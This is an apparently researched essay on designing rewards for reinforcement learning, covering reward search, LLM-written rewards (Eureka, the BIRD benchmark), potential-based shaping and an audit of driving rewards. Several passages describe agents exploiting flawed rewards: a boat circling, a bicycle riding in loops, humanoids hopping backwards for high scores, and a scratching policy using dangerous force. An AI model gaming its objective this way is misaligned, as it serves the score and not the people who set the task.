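When the worm was hidden, the bird whose reward was the designer's own objective did far worse than one that moved at random. The best reward found gave a weight of 0.147 to eating and 0.989 to trying neglected actions. These weights raised this learner's yield from one worm in more than 100,000 steps to one in about 13, even though they badly misstate the goal of the designer, who cares only about worms.

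The weights were fairly robust. Both in the dark room and with the fan, the extra terms penalised places where the bird's predictions were unreliable and rewarded actions it had rarely tried. With the fan, weights tuned in the dark room gave 78.2 worms per 1,000 steps, compared with 80.6 for weights tuned with the fan, and rounding the weights hardly changed either result. Both environments used the same learner, though, so these results don't show what happens when the learner changes.

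Sorg and colleagues built these worlds to expose particular limits, so we can't infer much about ordinary practice from the size of the gains. Their fifth experiment used a standard problem, Acrobot, in which a two-jointed arm must swing its tip above a line. The usual reward is −1 for every step until it succeeds. A reward of roughly the tip's height minus 0.1 worked better at every resolution of the agent's value estimates except the coarsest, and improving the reward often helped more than changing the resolution.

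The best reward can also change as a robot learns, even when the robot and its basic task stay the same. *SHOES* (2026) trains a four-legged robot in two stages. The first stage uses the usual shaping terms for posture and gait, which help the robot learn to walk. The second stage adapts the trained controller over 30,000 further steps and sets the weights of all those terms to zero, because keeping them made the robot stand still or walk too cautiously.

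### From hand tuning to search

Singh and colleagues could try every combination of values because their rewards had only a few numbers. The reward for a legged-robot controller needs more, and *HORIZON* (2026) lists fourteen weighted terms, eleven of them penalties. Even with only three candidate values for each weight, there would be 3¹⁴, or about 4.8 million, reward functions to train on.

*Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* (2025) found one set of reward coefficients that works for every robot in a large collection of generated bodies, so not every robot needs a new search. The penalties start at zero and rise steadily during training, which makes their exact values matter less. For the final experiments, the researchers still changed four coefficients on the humanoids to improve the style of their gait, including raising the speed weight from 2.0 to 3.0.

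Search methods that needed less computation came soon after the brute-force experiments. Sorg, Lewis and Singh (2010), in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, improved the reward in small steps during the agent's own lifetime. A later method, AutoRL, treats the reward's weights as hyperparameters and tunes them with the software that engineers already use for learning rates. Faust, Francis and Mehta (2019), in *Evolving Rewards to Automate Reinforcement Learning*, applied it to a simulated four-legged ant, a two-legged walker, a humanoid that has to travel and a humanoid that has to stand up. AutoRL picks a set of weights, trains an agent and measures its task metric over 50 episodes. It then uses a statistical model of the results so far to choose the next weights. Each search trained up to 1,000 agents, 100 at a time.

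Faust and colleagues also used the same software to tune the learner's hyperparameters while keeping the reward at its standard weights. The comparison is useful because a designer with a fixed budget has to choose how to use it. When the metric was distance travelled or height reached, reward search beat hyperparameter tuning on all four tasks with the algorithm SAC. Its lead was small on the simpler tasks and 489% on the travelling humanoid. With PPO, it did better on the walker and the travelling humanoid but not on the other two tasks.

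Part of that lead may be unrelated to the learner's limits. The standard reward mixes speed with penalties for effort and impact, so it is an imperfect proxy for distance, and AutoRL could reweight it into a better one. A second set of trials rules out this explanation by using the standard return as the metric, so that agents in the hyperparameter search trained on exactly the quantity they were scored on. The reward search trained agents on other weights and still won on all four tasks with SAC and on the same two with PPO. That result is hard to explain unless the altered weights made learning easier.

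Both searches found high scores, but the videos show that neither produced a humanoid that stands up. The humanoid whose weights came from optimising the standard return repeatedly jumped and fell. The one from the search on the height reached rose steadily, but only to just above kneeling.

### Eureka

AutoRL can reweight terms, but a person still has to write them. In Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, a language model (GPT-4) writes the whole reward function as a program, and repeated rounds of training and revision improve it. A later paper, *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), records one round from an actual run, in which a simulated robot arm has to press a button:

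1. The language model receives a description of the task and information about the environment, with any existing reward function removed.
2. It writes eight reward functions in Python. All eight pass an automatic check for errors.
3. PPO trains an agent on each reward for a million steps.
4. The task metric ranks the agents. The best succeeds 89% of the time and the worst never does. Eureka keeps the best reward and drops the other seven.
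5. The software describes in text how each component of that reward changed during training. Here the components are for reaching the button, pressing it and staying centred.
6. The language model uses this description to revise the winning reward for the next round.

In step 6 the model can change a number, change a term's form or add a new term. One of Ma and colleagues' examples does all three to a reward for turning an object in a robot hand. The model raises a constant from 20 to 30 so that the rotation reward falls off more steeply, replaces a raw distance with a score between 0 and 1, and adds a penalty for spinning too fast. It then combines the terms with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and −0.2. These numbers look no better founded than the ones people choose by feel. The difference is that Eureka trains an agent on each version and keeps the one that scores best.

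It also tries many more versions. Ma and colleagues ran five searches per task, each with five rounds of 16 candidates, for a total of up to 400 rewards. Picking the best of so many tends to overstate how good it is, a bias known as the winner's curse. The researchers removed much of that bias by training five new agents on each final reward before reporting its score.

Eureka's developers tested it on 29 tasks with ten simulated robots and compared its rewards with those written by the tasks' designers. According to the abstract, Eureka outperformed the human experts on 83% of tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. In the detailed results, it matched or exceeded the human rewards on all nine tasks in one set and 15 of 20 in the other. That is 24 of 29, or 83%, so the abstract's figure seems to include ties.

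Eureka did well even though every agent trained with the same hyperparameters, which other engineers had already tuned to work well with the human rewards. But the designers of those rewards probably didn't have 400 attempts with a score after each one, so the result doesn't show that the language model is better at designing rewards than they are.

Giving the model only the task metric, instead of the text summary in step 5, lowered the average score on the first set of tasks by 28.6%. Starting from a human-written reward also helped, even when that reward was poor. Ma and colleagues take this to mean that designers usually know which quantities matter but are worse at combining them, which fits what happened in Hungry Thirsty. Eureka's own rewards often correlated weakly with the human ones, and a few that correlated negatively performed much better than the human ones.

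Ma and colleagues also studied a case where the metric doesn't quite match what people want. They had a person watch a simulated humanoid run and type comments, which replaced the automatic summary. Twenty people then compared videos of the resulting runner and Eureka's original. A large majority preferred the new runner, although it was slower. Its gait was steadier and looked safer, which a speed score doesn't measure.

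### Eureka's successors and the BIRD benchmark

Many of Eureka's successors keep its loop and change one part. REvolve maintains several populations of rewards instead of a single winner, and in its original form people choose between videos of the agents. RF-Agent arranges its attempts in a search tree so that it can return to an earlier idea. CARD saves training time by first checking that a new reward scores stored successful runs above failed ones, a check that few of Booth and colleagues' survey respondents made. RDA replaces the task metric with a model that can read images, which judges frames from a video of the agent. LIMEN searches over what the agent observes as well as the reward.

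The published scores for these methods don't show which changes help, because the tests used different tasks, language models and learners. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (October 2026), by researchers at Anthropic, its fellows programme and the University of Edinburgh, introduces BIRD, a benchmark that implements 14 published methods in one shared program. The paper compares six of them (Eureka, RF-Agent, REvolve, R*, CARD and RDA) on simulated robot tasks from four suites. The language model Claude Opus 5 wrote every reward, and all the methods used the same learner within each suite. A full search trained 40 agents, in five rounds of eight.

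REvolve did best on three of the four suites and came behind RDA on the fourth. None of the other methods consistently beat the rest. CARD trained only four agents per search and did worse, but by less than you would expect from the tenfold difference in training.

The researchers then took 30 design choices, some from published methods and some of their own, and switched them on one at a time in Eureka, RDA and CARD. Only four clearly helped:

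- judging each agent by the saved copy that had the highest return under its own reward, instead of the last copy
- giving the language model a summary of the results
- ranking the candidates by task success
- letting the language model see its last four exchanges

The tests covered nine tasks with five seeds each, so they could have missed small benefits. With 30 comparisons, chance alone could also have produced one apparent success. Still, most of these choices had seemed sensible to experienced people, and the researchers say that many of their own proposals failed too. This suggests that intuition is little better for choosing how to search for a reward than for choosing the reward itself.

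Trial and error with measurement did better. Starting from RDA, the researchers tried 24 configurations on four tasks. The last one, which they called ERA-U, scored 0.21 higher than RDA on a scale from 0 to 1. They made ERA-S by changing one setting so that the environment's own reward ranks the candidates. ERA-U and ERA-S took the top two places in the overall ranking, and still did when the researchers excluded every task used during development.

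Later rounds of a search brought less and less improvement. The researchers think this is because most of the generated rewards are weighted sums, and later revisions mainly adjust the coefficients. If they're right, a language model partway through a search is doing much the same thing as the people in the survey, except that it has a score to check each change.

They also measured how far each round's best reward was from the *reference reward*, the one that comes with the environment. A distance of 0 means that two rewards have the same best policies, and unrelated rewards are about 0.7 apart. On Meta-World, a suite of robot-arm tasks, most methods stayed near 0.2. Over five rounds, the distance fell significantly in only one of 40 combinations of method and task and rose in ten. Being closer to the reference reward didn't predict a better score either. This agrees with Singh and colleagues'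 claim that a good training reward need not resemble the designer's objective. The support is weaker than it may seem, because the reference rewards are themselves handmade shaping rewards, not the task metric.

In BIRD, the researchers used PPO with default settings for Meta-World because a stronger learner solves several of the tasks under almost any reasonable reward. Sorg and colleagues found the same pattern with planning depth. This suggests that on easy tasks, some of the benefit of reward search would disappear with a better learner.

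### What a high score can hide

Two of the paper's authors rated 257 video clips of trained agents to see whether high scores meant good behaviour. They judged whether the agent completed the task in each clip and, in most clips, whether it did so naturally. Their completion ratings followed the benchmark score closely on Meta-World, with a rank correlation of 0.78. The correlation fell to 0.36 on Assistax, where a robot helps a simulated patient, and to 0.26 on HumanoidBench, where a humanoid has to walk or crawl.

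The clearest failures were on HumanoidBench. Of 67 trained policies, nine earned more than 75% of the reference reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. The humanoids flailed forward. To find out whether the learner or the reward caused the failures, the researchers wrote two controllers by hand, one that hops along facing backwards and one that rocks in place. Both earned about as much as the trained policies, so the reference reward doesn't require walking or crawling. Most of the methods had used that reward to rank their candidates on this suite.

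On Assistax, a policy for scratching a patient's itch also scored well on the reference reward, even though it pressed on the patient's arm at one point with more than 3 kilonewtons of force. That is roughly the weight of 300 kilograms and enough to cause severe pain. No method was consistently successful and natural on either suite.

The rating study is small. Both raters were authors who knew its purpose, although they couldn't see which method had produced a clip. Few clips had ratings from both, and on those the raters agreed well on completion (a correlation of 0.83) but less well on naturalness (0.54). Across all the suites, the raters gave 75 clips high marks for completion and called only 11 of those clearly unnatural. BIRD covers only robot control, and the researchers didn't vary the language model that wrote the rewards. These limits do little to weaken the finding about HumanoidBench,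 because anyone watching a humanoid hop backwards can see that it isn't walking.

Replacing the task metric with an automated judge doesn't solve the problem. On poor and middling policies, the judge in BIRD, also Claude Opus 5, was about as close to the benchmark score as the human raters were. Its average error nearly doubled on high-scoring policies, to about 0.42 on a 0-to-1 scale. A search that relies on such a judge therefore gets its least accurate scores when choosing between good policies.

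Automated search answers two complaints about tuning by feel. It does most of the labour and tries dozens or hundreds of rewards, where a person tries about four. But it treats the metric F as fixed, so any fault in F carries over into the rewards it selects, and a stronger search is more likely to find rewards that exploit that fault. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* predicts that the gap between score and naturalness will widen as the methods improve, unless naturalness becomes part of the objective. Adding the missing quantity may not be enough. The reference reward for scratching already had terms for contact force, but a return adds up a thousand steps, so one dangerous step may reduce it very little.

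## The case for treating the reward as a statement of the task

A search for rewards inherits any fault in the metric that guides it, so someone still has to specify correctly what the agent should achieve. Some researchers think the reward function should do only that. They consider it part of the problem, like the rules of a game, and think it should not be changed to suit one attempt at a solution. Sutton and Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook, advise designers to specify what the agent should achieve, not how. Russell and Norvig give almost the same advice in their textbook on artificial intelligence. Knox and colleagues, who cite both books, shorten it to "specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them".

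Some rewards meet this standard easily. If an agent gets −1 for every step until it reaches a goal, its return is the negative of the number of steps it took. If it gets 1 for winning a game and 0 otherwise, its expected return is its probability of winning. Knox recommends aiming for returns that are as easy to interpret as these. He also recommends leaving the discount factor out of the definition of episodic tasks, because discounting doesn't match how people value outcomes, though the learning algorithm may still use one.

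Knox calls a reward function perfectly aligned when it ranks outcomes, and gambles between outcomes, in the same order as the people with a stake in the task. This definition doesn't depend on the learner, whereas Singh and colleagues' formula defines the best reward only for a particular learner. If Knox is right, switching learning algorithms is never a reason to change the reward.

The view assumes that a sum of numbers can express what people want. Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that this is true of "all of what we mean by goals and purposes". In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues set out to specify the conditions under which the hypothesis is true. Booth and colleagues note that, in practice, some task metrics can't be split into a reward for each step.

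They also noted that Sutton and Barto broke their own rule. The Dyna-Q+ agent in their textbook gets an extra reward for exploring, which guides how the agent learns and is unrelated to what people want it to achieve. Learners often need this kind of help, so anyone who holds the strict view needs a way to provide it without changing the task.

### Potential-based shaping

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. At first they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, because it earned a reward on the half of each circle that led towards the goal and received no penalty on the other half.

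A year later, Ng, Harada and Russell published a kind of shaping reward that can't make such a loop profitable. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is higher for more promising states. Whenever the agent moves from s to a new state s′, it receives this on top of the task reward:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The potential works like height on a map. The agent gains reward for climbing and loses it for coming back down. Over an episode that passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_T, the discounted shaping rewards add up to

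[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) from the second, and the same happens at every later step, so only the first and last terms remain. If the designer gives every final state a potential of zero, the total is −Φ(s₀), whatever the agent did in between. In a task that never ends, the last term shrinks towards zero with γᵀ, provided the potentials are bounded.

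Shaping therefore changes the expected return of every policy from a given start by the same amount, so the policies keep their ranking and a nearly optimal policy is still nearly optimal.

In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of slides on the 1999 paper, Klassen (2016) illustrates this with a bicycle on a track of four positions in a row, followed by the goal. Each move between positions gives a reward of −1, the move into the goal gives 100, and there is no discounting. Suppose the bicycle starts at the first position and the designer adds 3 for every forward move between positions. A forward move now gives 2 and a backward move still gives −1, so each round trip between neighboring positions gives a total of 1.

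The potential-based version assigns potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 to the four positions and 9 to the goal. A forward move between positions again adds 3 to the reward, but a backward move now subtracts 3.

| Route | Task reward only | With 3 for each forward move | With potential-based shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 97 | 106 | 106 |
| One move back on the way | 95 | 107 | 104 |
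| Ten moves back on the way | 77 | 116 | 86 |

With the simple bonus, the bicycle does better the longer it dithers. With potential-based shaping, every route earns exactly 9 more than under the task reward alone, because 9 is the difference in potential between the goal and the start. (The goal's potential doesn't need to be zero here, since the task has no discounting and an episode can't end anywhere else.)

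### Where the guarantee stops

A coding mistake can easily violate the proof's assumptions. Suppose a designer leaves out the γ and rewards the plain difference Φ(s′) − Φ(s), while the agent maximises a discounted return with γ = 0.99. Moving from a potential of 0 to one of 10 gives a reward of 10, and moving straight back gives a penalty of 10 one step later, which is discounted to 9.9. Each round trip therefore yields a net reward of 0.1, so the bicycle agent is again rewarded for riding in circles.

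Time limits can cause a similar problem. If the software cuts an episode off after 500 steps and treats that as a true ending, the leftover term γᵀΦ(s_T) rewards the agent for being in a high-potential state when time runs out. Knox says designers often overlook the theorem's other assumptions too. One is that the learner stores a separate value for every state, which a small table can do but a neural network doesn't. Another, for undiscounted tasks, is that every policy eventually ends the episode.

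Most of the shaping terms in real reward functions don't have this form. A robot that walks in a circle back to the same state should receive a total of zero from undiscounted potential-based shaping, but it still incurs a torque penalty on every step. The same goes for a penalty on changing lanes. The theorem doesn't cover such terms, however sensible they look.

An unchanged best policy also does not guarantee faster learning. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that giving a Q-learner potential-based rewards is the same as leaving its rewards alone and adding Φ(s) to its starting value estimates. Given the same experiences, the two learners make the same updates, and they behave identically under almost all the usual rules for choosing actions. Adding Φ(s) in this way is close to Sutton and Barto's recommendation to put hints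 about good behaviour in the starting policy or value estimates.

A bad potential also does the same damage as bad starting estimates. When the estimates start too low, the time a learner needs to find the goal even once can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. Optimistic estimates reduce this to polynomial growth in environments without randomness. The ideal potential for a state would be the best return the agent could get from there, but a designer who knew that would already have solved the task. In one experiment, Ng and colleagues used a rough guess instead. On a grid where moves went in the intended direction about 80% of the time, they set the potential to minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8.

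Potential-based shaping preserves the task reward's ranking of policies even when that ranking is wrong. Adding it to the CoastRunners score might help the boat learn to circle sooner.

### An audit of driving rewards

Knox and colleagues examined whether published reward functions follow the textbook advice. They collected 19 papers on reinforcement learning for autonomous driving, including every one they could find from a leading robotics or machine learning venue. For ten of these, they tried to reconstruct the whole task, usually by writing to the authors. They then applied eight checks. They consider failing any of the first five a flaw in the reward, and failing any of the last three a warning.

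| Check | Sign of trouble | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | The reward encourages a way of driving, with no guarantee that the best policy stays the same | 13 of 19 papers shaped the reward, and 2 more arguably did |
| Preference order | People agree that one drive is better, but the other has the higher return | 7 of 9 rewards gave a crash halfway a higher return than staying parked |
| Risk tolerance | Driving beats parking even at a crash rate that people would reject | None of 9 demanded safer driving than a drunk teenager's |
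| Learnable loopholes | The trained agent does something undesirable that raises its return | No catastrophic cases, one mild one |
| Missing attributes | No term measures an outcome that people care about | All 10 lacked at least one |
| Redundant attributes | Two terms measure the same outcome | No count |
| Trial-and-error design | The designer tuned the reward to improve the agent's performance | All 8 teams that described their process had done this |
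| Incomplete description | The paper omits part of the task, such as the discount factor or the length of a time step | 9 of 10 |

Knox and colleagues had to judge what counts as shaping and which outcomes a driving reward should include, so other readers might reach somewhat different totals for those two checks. The preference check depends much less on judgment, because the returns are calculated from the published numbers.

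A reward from Min and colleagues (2019), included in Knox's lecture, shows how a reward function can rank outcomes in the wrong order. It gives (v − 40)/40 per step for a speed of v kilometres per hour, up to 80, and −10 for a collision. A car at top speed receives 1 per step, so ten steps offset the penalty for a collision. A penalty of −10 looks severe next to a reward of 1, but that comparison ignores the total over many steps. Booth and colleagues' participants made the same mistake when they ranked single states.

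Nearly all the papers trained their agents with discounting, but Knox and colleagues compared undiscounted returns. This difference is unlikely to have made the rewards look worse than they are, because when a drive earns steady rewards and then ends in a crash, discounting shrinks the crash penalty more than the rewards before it.

The shaping results are less dramatic but may matter more for how people read the papers. Eight of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues studied closely used shaping. None separated the shaping from the task reward or discussed whether the shaping was safe, and only three reported returns. When a trained car kept crashing in one of the five that didn't report returns, readers couldn't tell whether the algorithm had failed to maximise the reward or had maximised a bad one.

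The mild loophole was in a racing game, where the reward favoured the middle of the track. The paper itself notes that the car therefore failed to take the best line. Knox and colleagues suspect that catastrophic loopholes were absent because trial and error had already removed them. If so, this counts in favour of trial and error, the method they criticise, although it catches only the loopholes that an agent happens to find during tuning. They also mildly object to the term "reward hacking", because it implies that the agent is at fault for correctly optimising a flawed objective. To confirm a suspected loophole, they suggest taking a recorded run, editing out the bad behaviour while changing as little else as possible, and comparing the returns of the two versions.

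### The indifference test

A reward can put success above parking and parking above a crash and still be reckless, because driving is a gamble. Knox and colleagues' third check asks how good the odds must be before driving beats parking. Call the chance of success p and suppose that every unsuccessful trip ends in a crash. The break-even point is where

G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

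with G standing for the return. Suppose a successful trip returns 10, staying parked returns 0 and a crash returns −5. Then 0 = 10p − 5(1 − p), which gives p = 1/3. A car that crashes on just under two trips in three has a higher expected return than a car that stays parked.

Knox's lecture uses −50 for the crash, which sounds strict. But a car that succeeds on 90% of its trips and crashes on the other 10% has an expected return of 9 − 5 = 4, so driving still wins. To compare rewards with human drivers, Knox and colleagues convert p into kilometres per collision by multiplying the length of a trip by p/(1 − p) + 0.5. The half is there because the crash happens halfway. For a trip of 10 kilometres, with success still at 10 and parking at 0, the conversion gives:

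| Return for a crash | Break-even crash rate | Kilometres per collision |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | 2 trips in 3 | 10 |
| −50 | 1 in 6 | 55 |
| −500 | 1 in 51 | 505 |
| −50,000 | 1 in 5,001 | 50,005 |

Few people would guess from looking at −500 that it corresponds to a crash every 505 kilometres.

As a human benchmark, Knox and colleagues used the crash rate of American drivers aged 16 and 17, multiplied by 37, an estimate of the extra risk from drunk driving. Even the strictest of the nine rewards made driving worthwhile for a car that crashes 2,000 times as often as these drunk teenagers, or about 74,000 times as often as teenage drivers in general. The estimates are rough, and one of the nine papers was about a racing game, which real-world safety standards don't fit, but neither point explains much of so large a gap.

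The intersection reward with a break-even collision risk of one in eleven was one of the two that passed the preference check, but it fails this check.

The weights have to be right wherever the agent faces a trade-off between outcomes, and on real roads it nearly always does. A defender of these rewards could reply that parking isn't a serious option, because a safe, successful drive has the highest return and a good enough learner would therefore drive safely. That holds only if driving safely doesn't mean giving up other rewards. With returns of 10 for a successful drive and −5 for a crash, each extra percentage point of crash risk lowers the expected return by 0.15, and a modest bonus for speed can outweigh that.

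The learner's settings can also undo a carefully chosen reward. Knox gives the example of a reward of −1,000,000 for a collision and +1 for reaching the destination, in software that clips rewards, replacing any value outside a fixed range with the nearest limit. If the range is −1 to 1, the agent learns from a collision penalty of −1, and driving earns an average reward of zero when half of all trips end in a crash.

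### Two reward functions instead of one

Knox, who worked on both the audit and the Hungry Thirsty study, recommends writing two reward functions. The first is the task reward, which measures outcomes and contains no shaping. The second is optional and contains any shaping. The agent trains on the sum of the two, but the designer evaluates it by the task reward. The two functions can have different discount factors.

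Keeping the task reward separate from the shaping terms makes failures easier to diagnose, because the designer can plot both returns during training. If the return with shaping rises while the task return falls, the shaping is pulling the agent away from the task. If neither rises, the learner may be failing to learn, and a larger penalty in the task reward is unlikely to help. A designer who sees only a single weighted sum of fourteen terms can't tell these cases apart.

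Knox and colleagues object to tuning rewards by trial and error, partly on principle and partly because of its side effects. For example, if a designer tunes a reward with one algorithm and then uses it to compare several, that algorithm has an unfair advantage. Booth and colleagues point out that this also affects ablation studies, in which researchers remove one component of an algorithm to see whether it was useful. If they tuned the reward with the component in place, removing it may lower performance even when the component is worthless.

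Still, the strict view allows two kinds of trial and error:

- The designer may tune the shaping function freely, because it is part of the solution.
- The designer may change the task reward after watching an agent, if the behaviour has changed the designer's mind about what the task is. The change must then reflect the new understanding and nothing else.

A designer who sees the CoastRunners boat circling and realises that the score doesn't reward finishing the race is justified in adding a finishing bonus. But if the boat keeps circling because it has never reached the finish, the designer should not raise the bonus, because they have learned something about the boat's exploration and nothing about the value of finishing. People who watched Eureka's simulated runner preferred a slower, steadier gait, which is a good reason to add steadiness to the task.

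The second permission is easy to abuse. Designers who have watched twenty bad runs can persuade themselves that they always cared more about smoothness, and nobody else can check whether they did. It would help to write down the reason for each change and to ask whether the change would still make sense with a different learner.

The designer must also choose the weights of the task reward. Knox suggests choosing the simplest outcomes that separate success from failure, adding them up with weights, and adjusting the weights until the reward ranks outcomes and gambles as the designer does. This is still tuning, but the designer tunes against judgements about outcomes and doesn't have to train an agent first. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) similarly starts from a description of the task in ordinary language, derives measurable outcomes, selects a small subset, and fits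 the weights to a person's stated preferences. The resulting reward can only be as good as those preferences. Muslimani and colleagues likewise warn that their alignment score may mislead designers if people report preferences they don't really hold.

For driving, it isn't clear whose preferences should count. Knox and colleagues list passengers, pedestrians, nearby residents, manufacturers, regulators and others, and add that the right weighting of these groups may differ between regions. When they wrote, they had found no research on measuring how well a reward serves such a group. Knox also concedes that a learning system can't measure everything that people value. The advice to write down the true reward is therefore much harder to follow for a car than for a board game.

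This view overlaps with the case for tuning the reward to the learner, because Singh and colleagues also keep two functions, fitness and reward. Knox would call the difference between them shaping, and would let a designer tune it. The two sides still disagree about whether the shaped reward must keep the same best policy. Preserving the best policy was of little use to Sorg and colleagues' bird when the worm was hidden, because the bird couldn't find that policy.

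A compromise is to search only among rewards that encode the right policy. According to Booth and colleagues, Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022) used linear programming, a standard optimisation method, to construct such rewards that also let the agent learn quickly. They tested this mostly with one Q-learning algorithm at fixed settings. The method requires knowing the right policy beforehand, which limits it to small problems or to research on what rewards that speed up learning have in common.

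### The car that never moves

The main practical objection to a strict task reward is that the agent may learn to do nothing. A car that has only begun to learn crashes constantly. If the collision penalty reflects how bad a crash really is, the car may get a higher return from parking than from driving at its current skill, and then it stops gathering the experience it needs to improve. Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen, and say that parking would be the right choice because the car's current policy isn't safe enough to drive.

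They reply that a lenient penalty is a poor solution, because the penalty that keeps the car moving depends on how well it drives at the moment. With 10 for success and 0 for parking, a car that crashes on a fraction q of its trips does better by driving only if the penalty is smaller than 10(1 − q)/q:

| Current crash rate | Largest penalty that keeps the car driving |
|---|---|
| 9 trips in 10 | 1.1 |
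| 1 in 2 | 10 |
| 1 in 10 | 90 |
| 1 in 100 | 990 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99,990 |

A designer who tunes the penalty early in training will end up with a number near the top of this table, which will be far too lenient for a car that has learned to drive. Since the task doesn't change as the car improves, the task reward shouldn't either.

Knox and colleagues suggest two solutions. One is to start with a policy that already drives reasonably well, so that the car never passes through the stage where parking is its best option. The other is to fix the true collision penalty in advance, start training with a much smaller one, and raise it step by step to the true value. The smaller penalties count as shaping, and once the penalty reaches its true value, the agent trains on the task reward itself.

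Knox and colleagues propose this schedule without testing it, and it still requires some guesswork. If the penalty rises faster than the car improves, the car learns to stay parked, and if it rises too slowly, training takes longer than necessary. Designers of legged robots already use similar schedules with some success, but they also tune the final weights. In Knox and colleagues' version, the designer can set the pace by trial and error, but must choose the final penalty by judging how many crashes are acceptable.

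## The case for checking the rest of the pipeline first

Many practitioners leave the reward alone until they have checked the rest of the pipeline. They say that poor behaviour often comes from a bug, a bad hyperparameter, a missing observation or the simulator. For example, a well-chosen collision penalty won't help a car whose camera images reach the network in the wrong format. They add that a new coefficient may improve the behaviour by compensating for a fault without removing it. If someone later fixes the fault, the coefficient will be wrong.

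Checking the rest of the pipeline first makes sense both for people who tune rewards freely and for people who treat them as fixed, since both need a learner that works. It is hard to tell whether they have one, because the network keeps learning from whatever numbers it receives, even if they are wrong. Bouchoucha, Haj Yahmed and colleagues (2024) point out that faults in deep reinforcement learning software often cause unexpected behaviour without any explicit failure.

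### Accounts from practitioners

Elle Miller, a doctoral student who trains robot hands and arms, was stuck for weeks on what she calls a basic task. As a last resort she ran a hyperparameter sweep, training with many combinations of settings and comparing the results, and found that the settings were the problem. In *The art of robot reinforcement learning* (2026), she writes that she had put off the sweep because it felt like "too much effort" compared with tinkering with reward functions.

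The survey by Booth and colleagues only weakly supports the idea that people edit the reward because hyperparameters are unpleasant to tune. Miller's account supports it directly, but it is one person's recollection. She doesn't say how much of those weeks she spent on the reward, or whether her first reward would have worked with the new settings.

In another case, she had trouble training an agent to pick up an object using colour images. She plotted the images from all 512 simulated copies of the scene at once and found that some looked drastically different from the rest. Extending the ground plane fixed the problem.

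Matthew Rahtz lost more time while reproducing a system in which a network learns the reward from human judgements. His training runs failed for a couple of months, although the reward network's accuracy looked fine throughout. In *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper* (2018), he explains that the policy and the reward network both received images, but he had forgotten to normalise them (rescale their values to a standard range) for the reward network.

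Rahtz found the clue when he started feeding in the difference between successive frames instead of the frames themselves, and training went much better for no obvious reason. He was tempted to carry on, but he asked why the change had helped and realised that subtracting one frame from the next sets the unchanging background to zero, which pointed to a normalisation problem. If he had kept the new inputs and moved on, they would have hidden the bug.

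Rahtz also found a mistake in the implementation of dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Correcting it completely broke training, evidently because something else in the system had come to depend on the mistake. A correct repair can therefore make the results worse, which makes it harder to check the pipeline after tuning the reward.

In a blog post on debugging reinforcement learning, Andy Jones advises people to assume they have a bug. AgileRL's *Debugging Reinforcement Learning* recommends the post to users of its software library. A good argument for this advice is that a test that isolates one piece of code may take seconds, while a fair comparison of two rewards takes many full training runs. With fewer runs, noise can make a useless change to the reward look good.

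These accounts show that such faults exist and can take months to find, but not how common they are. Nobody appears to have measured how often a reward edit hides a fault elsewhere, and people are more likely to write about a bug that took them two months to find than about a coefficient they fixed in an afternoon. The rest of the case relies mostly on arguments about what a reward edit does inside the learner.

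### How much the environment matters

There is better evidence that parts of the pipeline other than the reward have large effects. *Learning to Locomote* (Reda, Tao and van de Panne, 2020) trained simulated walking bodies with one algorithm, TD3, varied the design of the environment, and averaged each result over ten seeds.

Starting positions had a large effect on scores. A two-legged walker trained from nearly the same pose each time scored 2,459 from that pose, but only 10 from the widest range of poses. Training on the widest range raised the second score to 585. Someone who saw the first walker fall might increase the penalty for falling, but the walker would still never have practised starting from the poses in which it falls.

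The best control frequency differed between bodies. The humanoid learned best when it held each action for three or four simulator steps, and the four-legged ant when it held each for two. The walker and the one-legged hopper learned best when they chose a new action at every step. Removing the inputs that register contact with the ground made the ant perform worse but didn't affect the final return of the hopper, the walker or a running body called HalfCheetah.

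Reda and colleagues caution that these are fairly simple benchmarks and that other algorithms may respond differently. Their experiments also measure the effect of deliberately changing a setting, not how often designers choose a bad one. Still, a designer who sees a humanoid learning slowly cannot tell from its behaviour whether the cause is the control frequency or a reward coefficient.

### Reward scale and exploration

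Many algorithms add an entropy bonus to the reward. Entropy, written H, measures how varied the policy's actions are, and the bonus βH keeps the agent trying different things. If the designer multiplies every reward by c, the agent maximises

c·r + βH = c·(r + (β/c)·H)

Multiplying the whole objective by a positive constant doesn't change which policy is best, so doubling all the rewards has the same effect on the best policy as halving β.

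Suppose an agent chooses once between an action that earns a reward of 1 and one that earns 0. With an entropy bonus weighted by β, the best policy picks each action with probability proportional to e^(r/β), where r is the action's reward. At β = 0.5, it picks the better action 88% of the time. Doubling the rewards raises this to 98%, and so does halving β to 0.25.

Suppose a robot's movements are jittery because β is too high. The designer triples the speed weight and the jitter goes away. If the speed term supplies most of the return, this has roughly the same effect as dividing β by three. The designer concludes that speed was underweighted, and the reward now overstates the importance of speed relative to energy use and joint wear.

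PyTorch's guide *Things to consider when debugging RL* suggests either tuning the entropy bonus or changing the magnitude of the rewards when entropy falls too quickly or too slowly. Both are sensible ways to help the agent learn, but rescaling some reward terms and not others can also change which behavior the reward favors. Tuning the bonus leaves the reward function unchanged.

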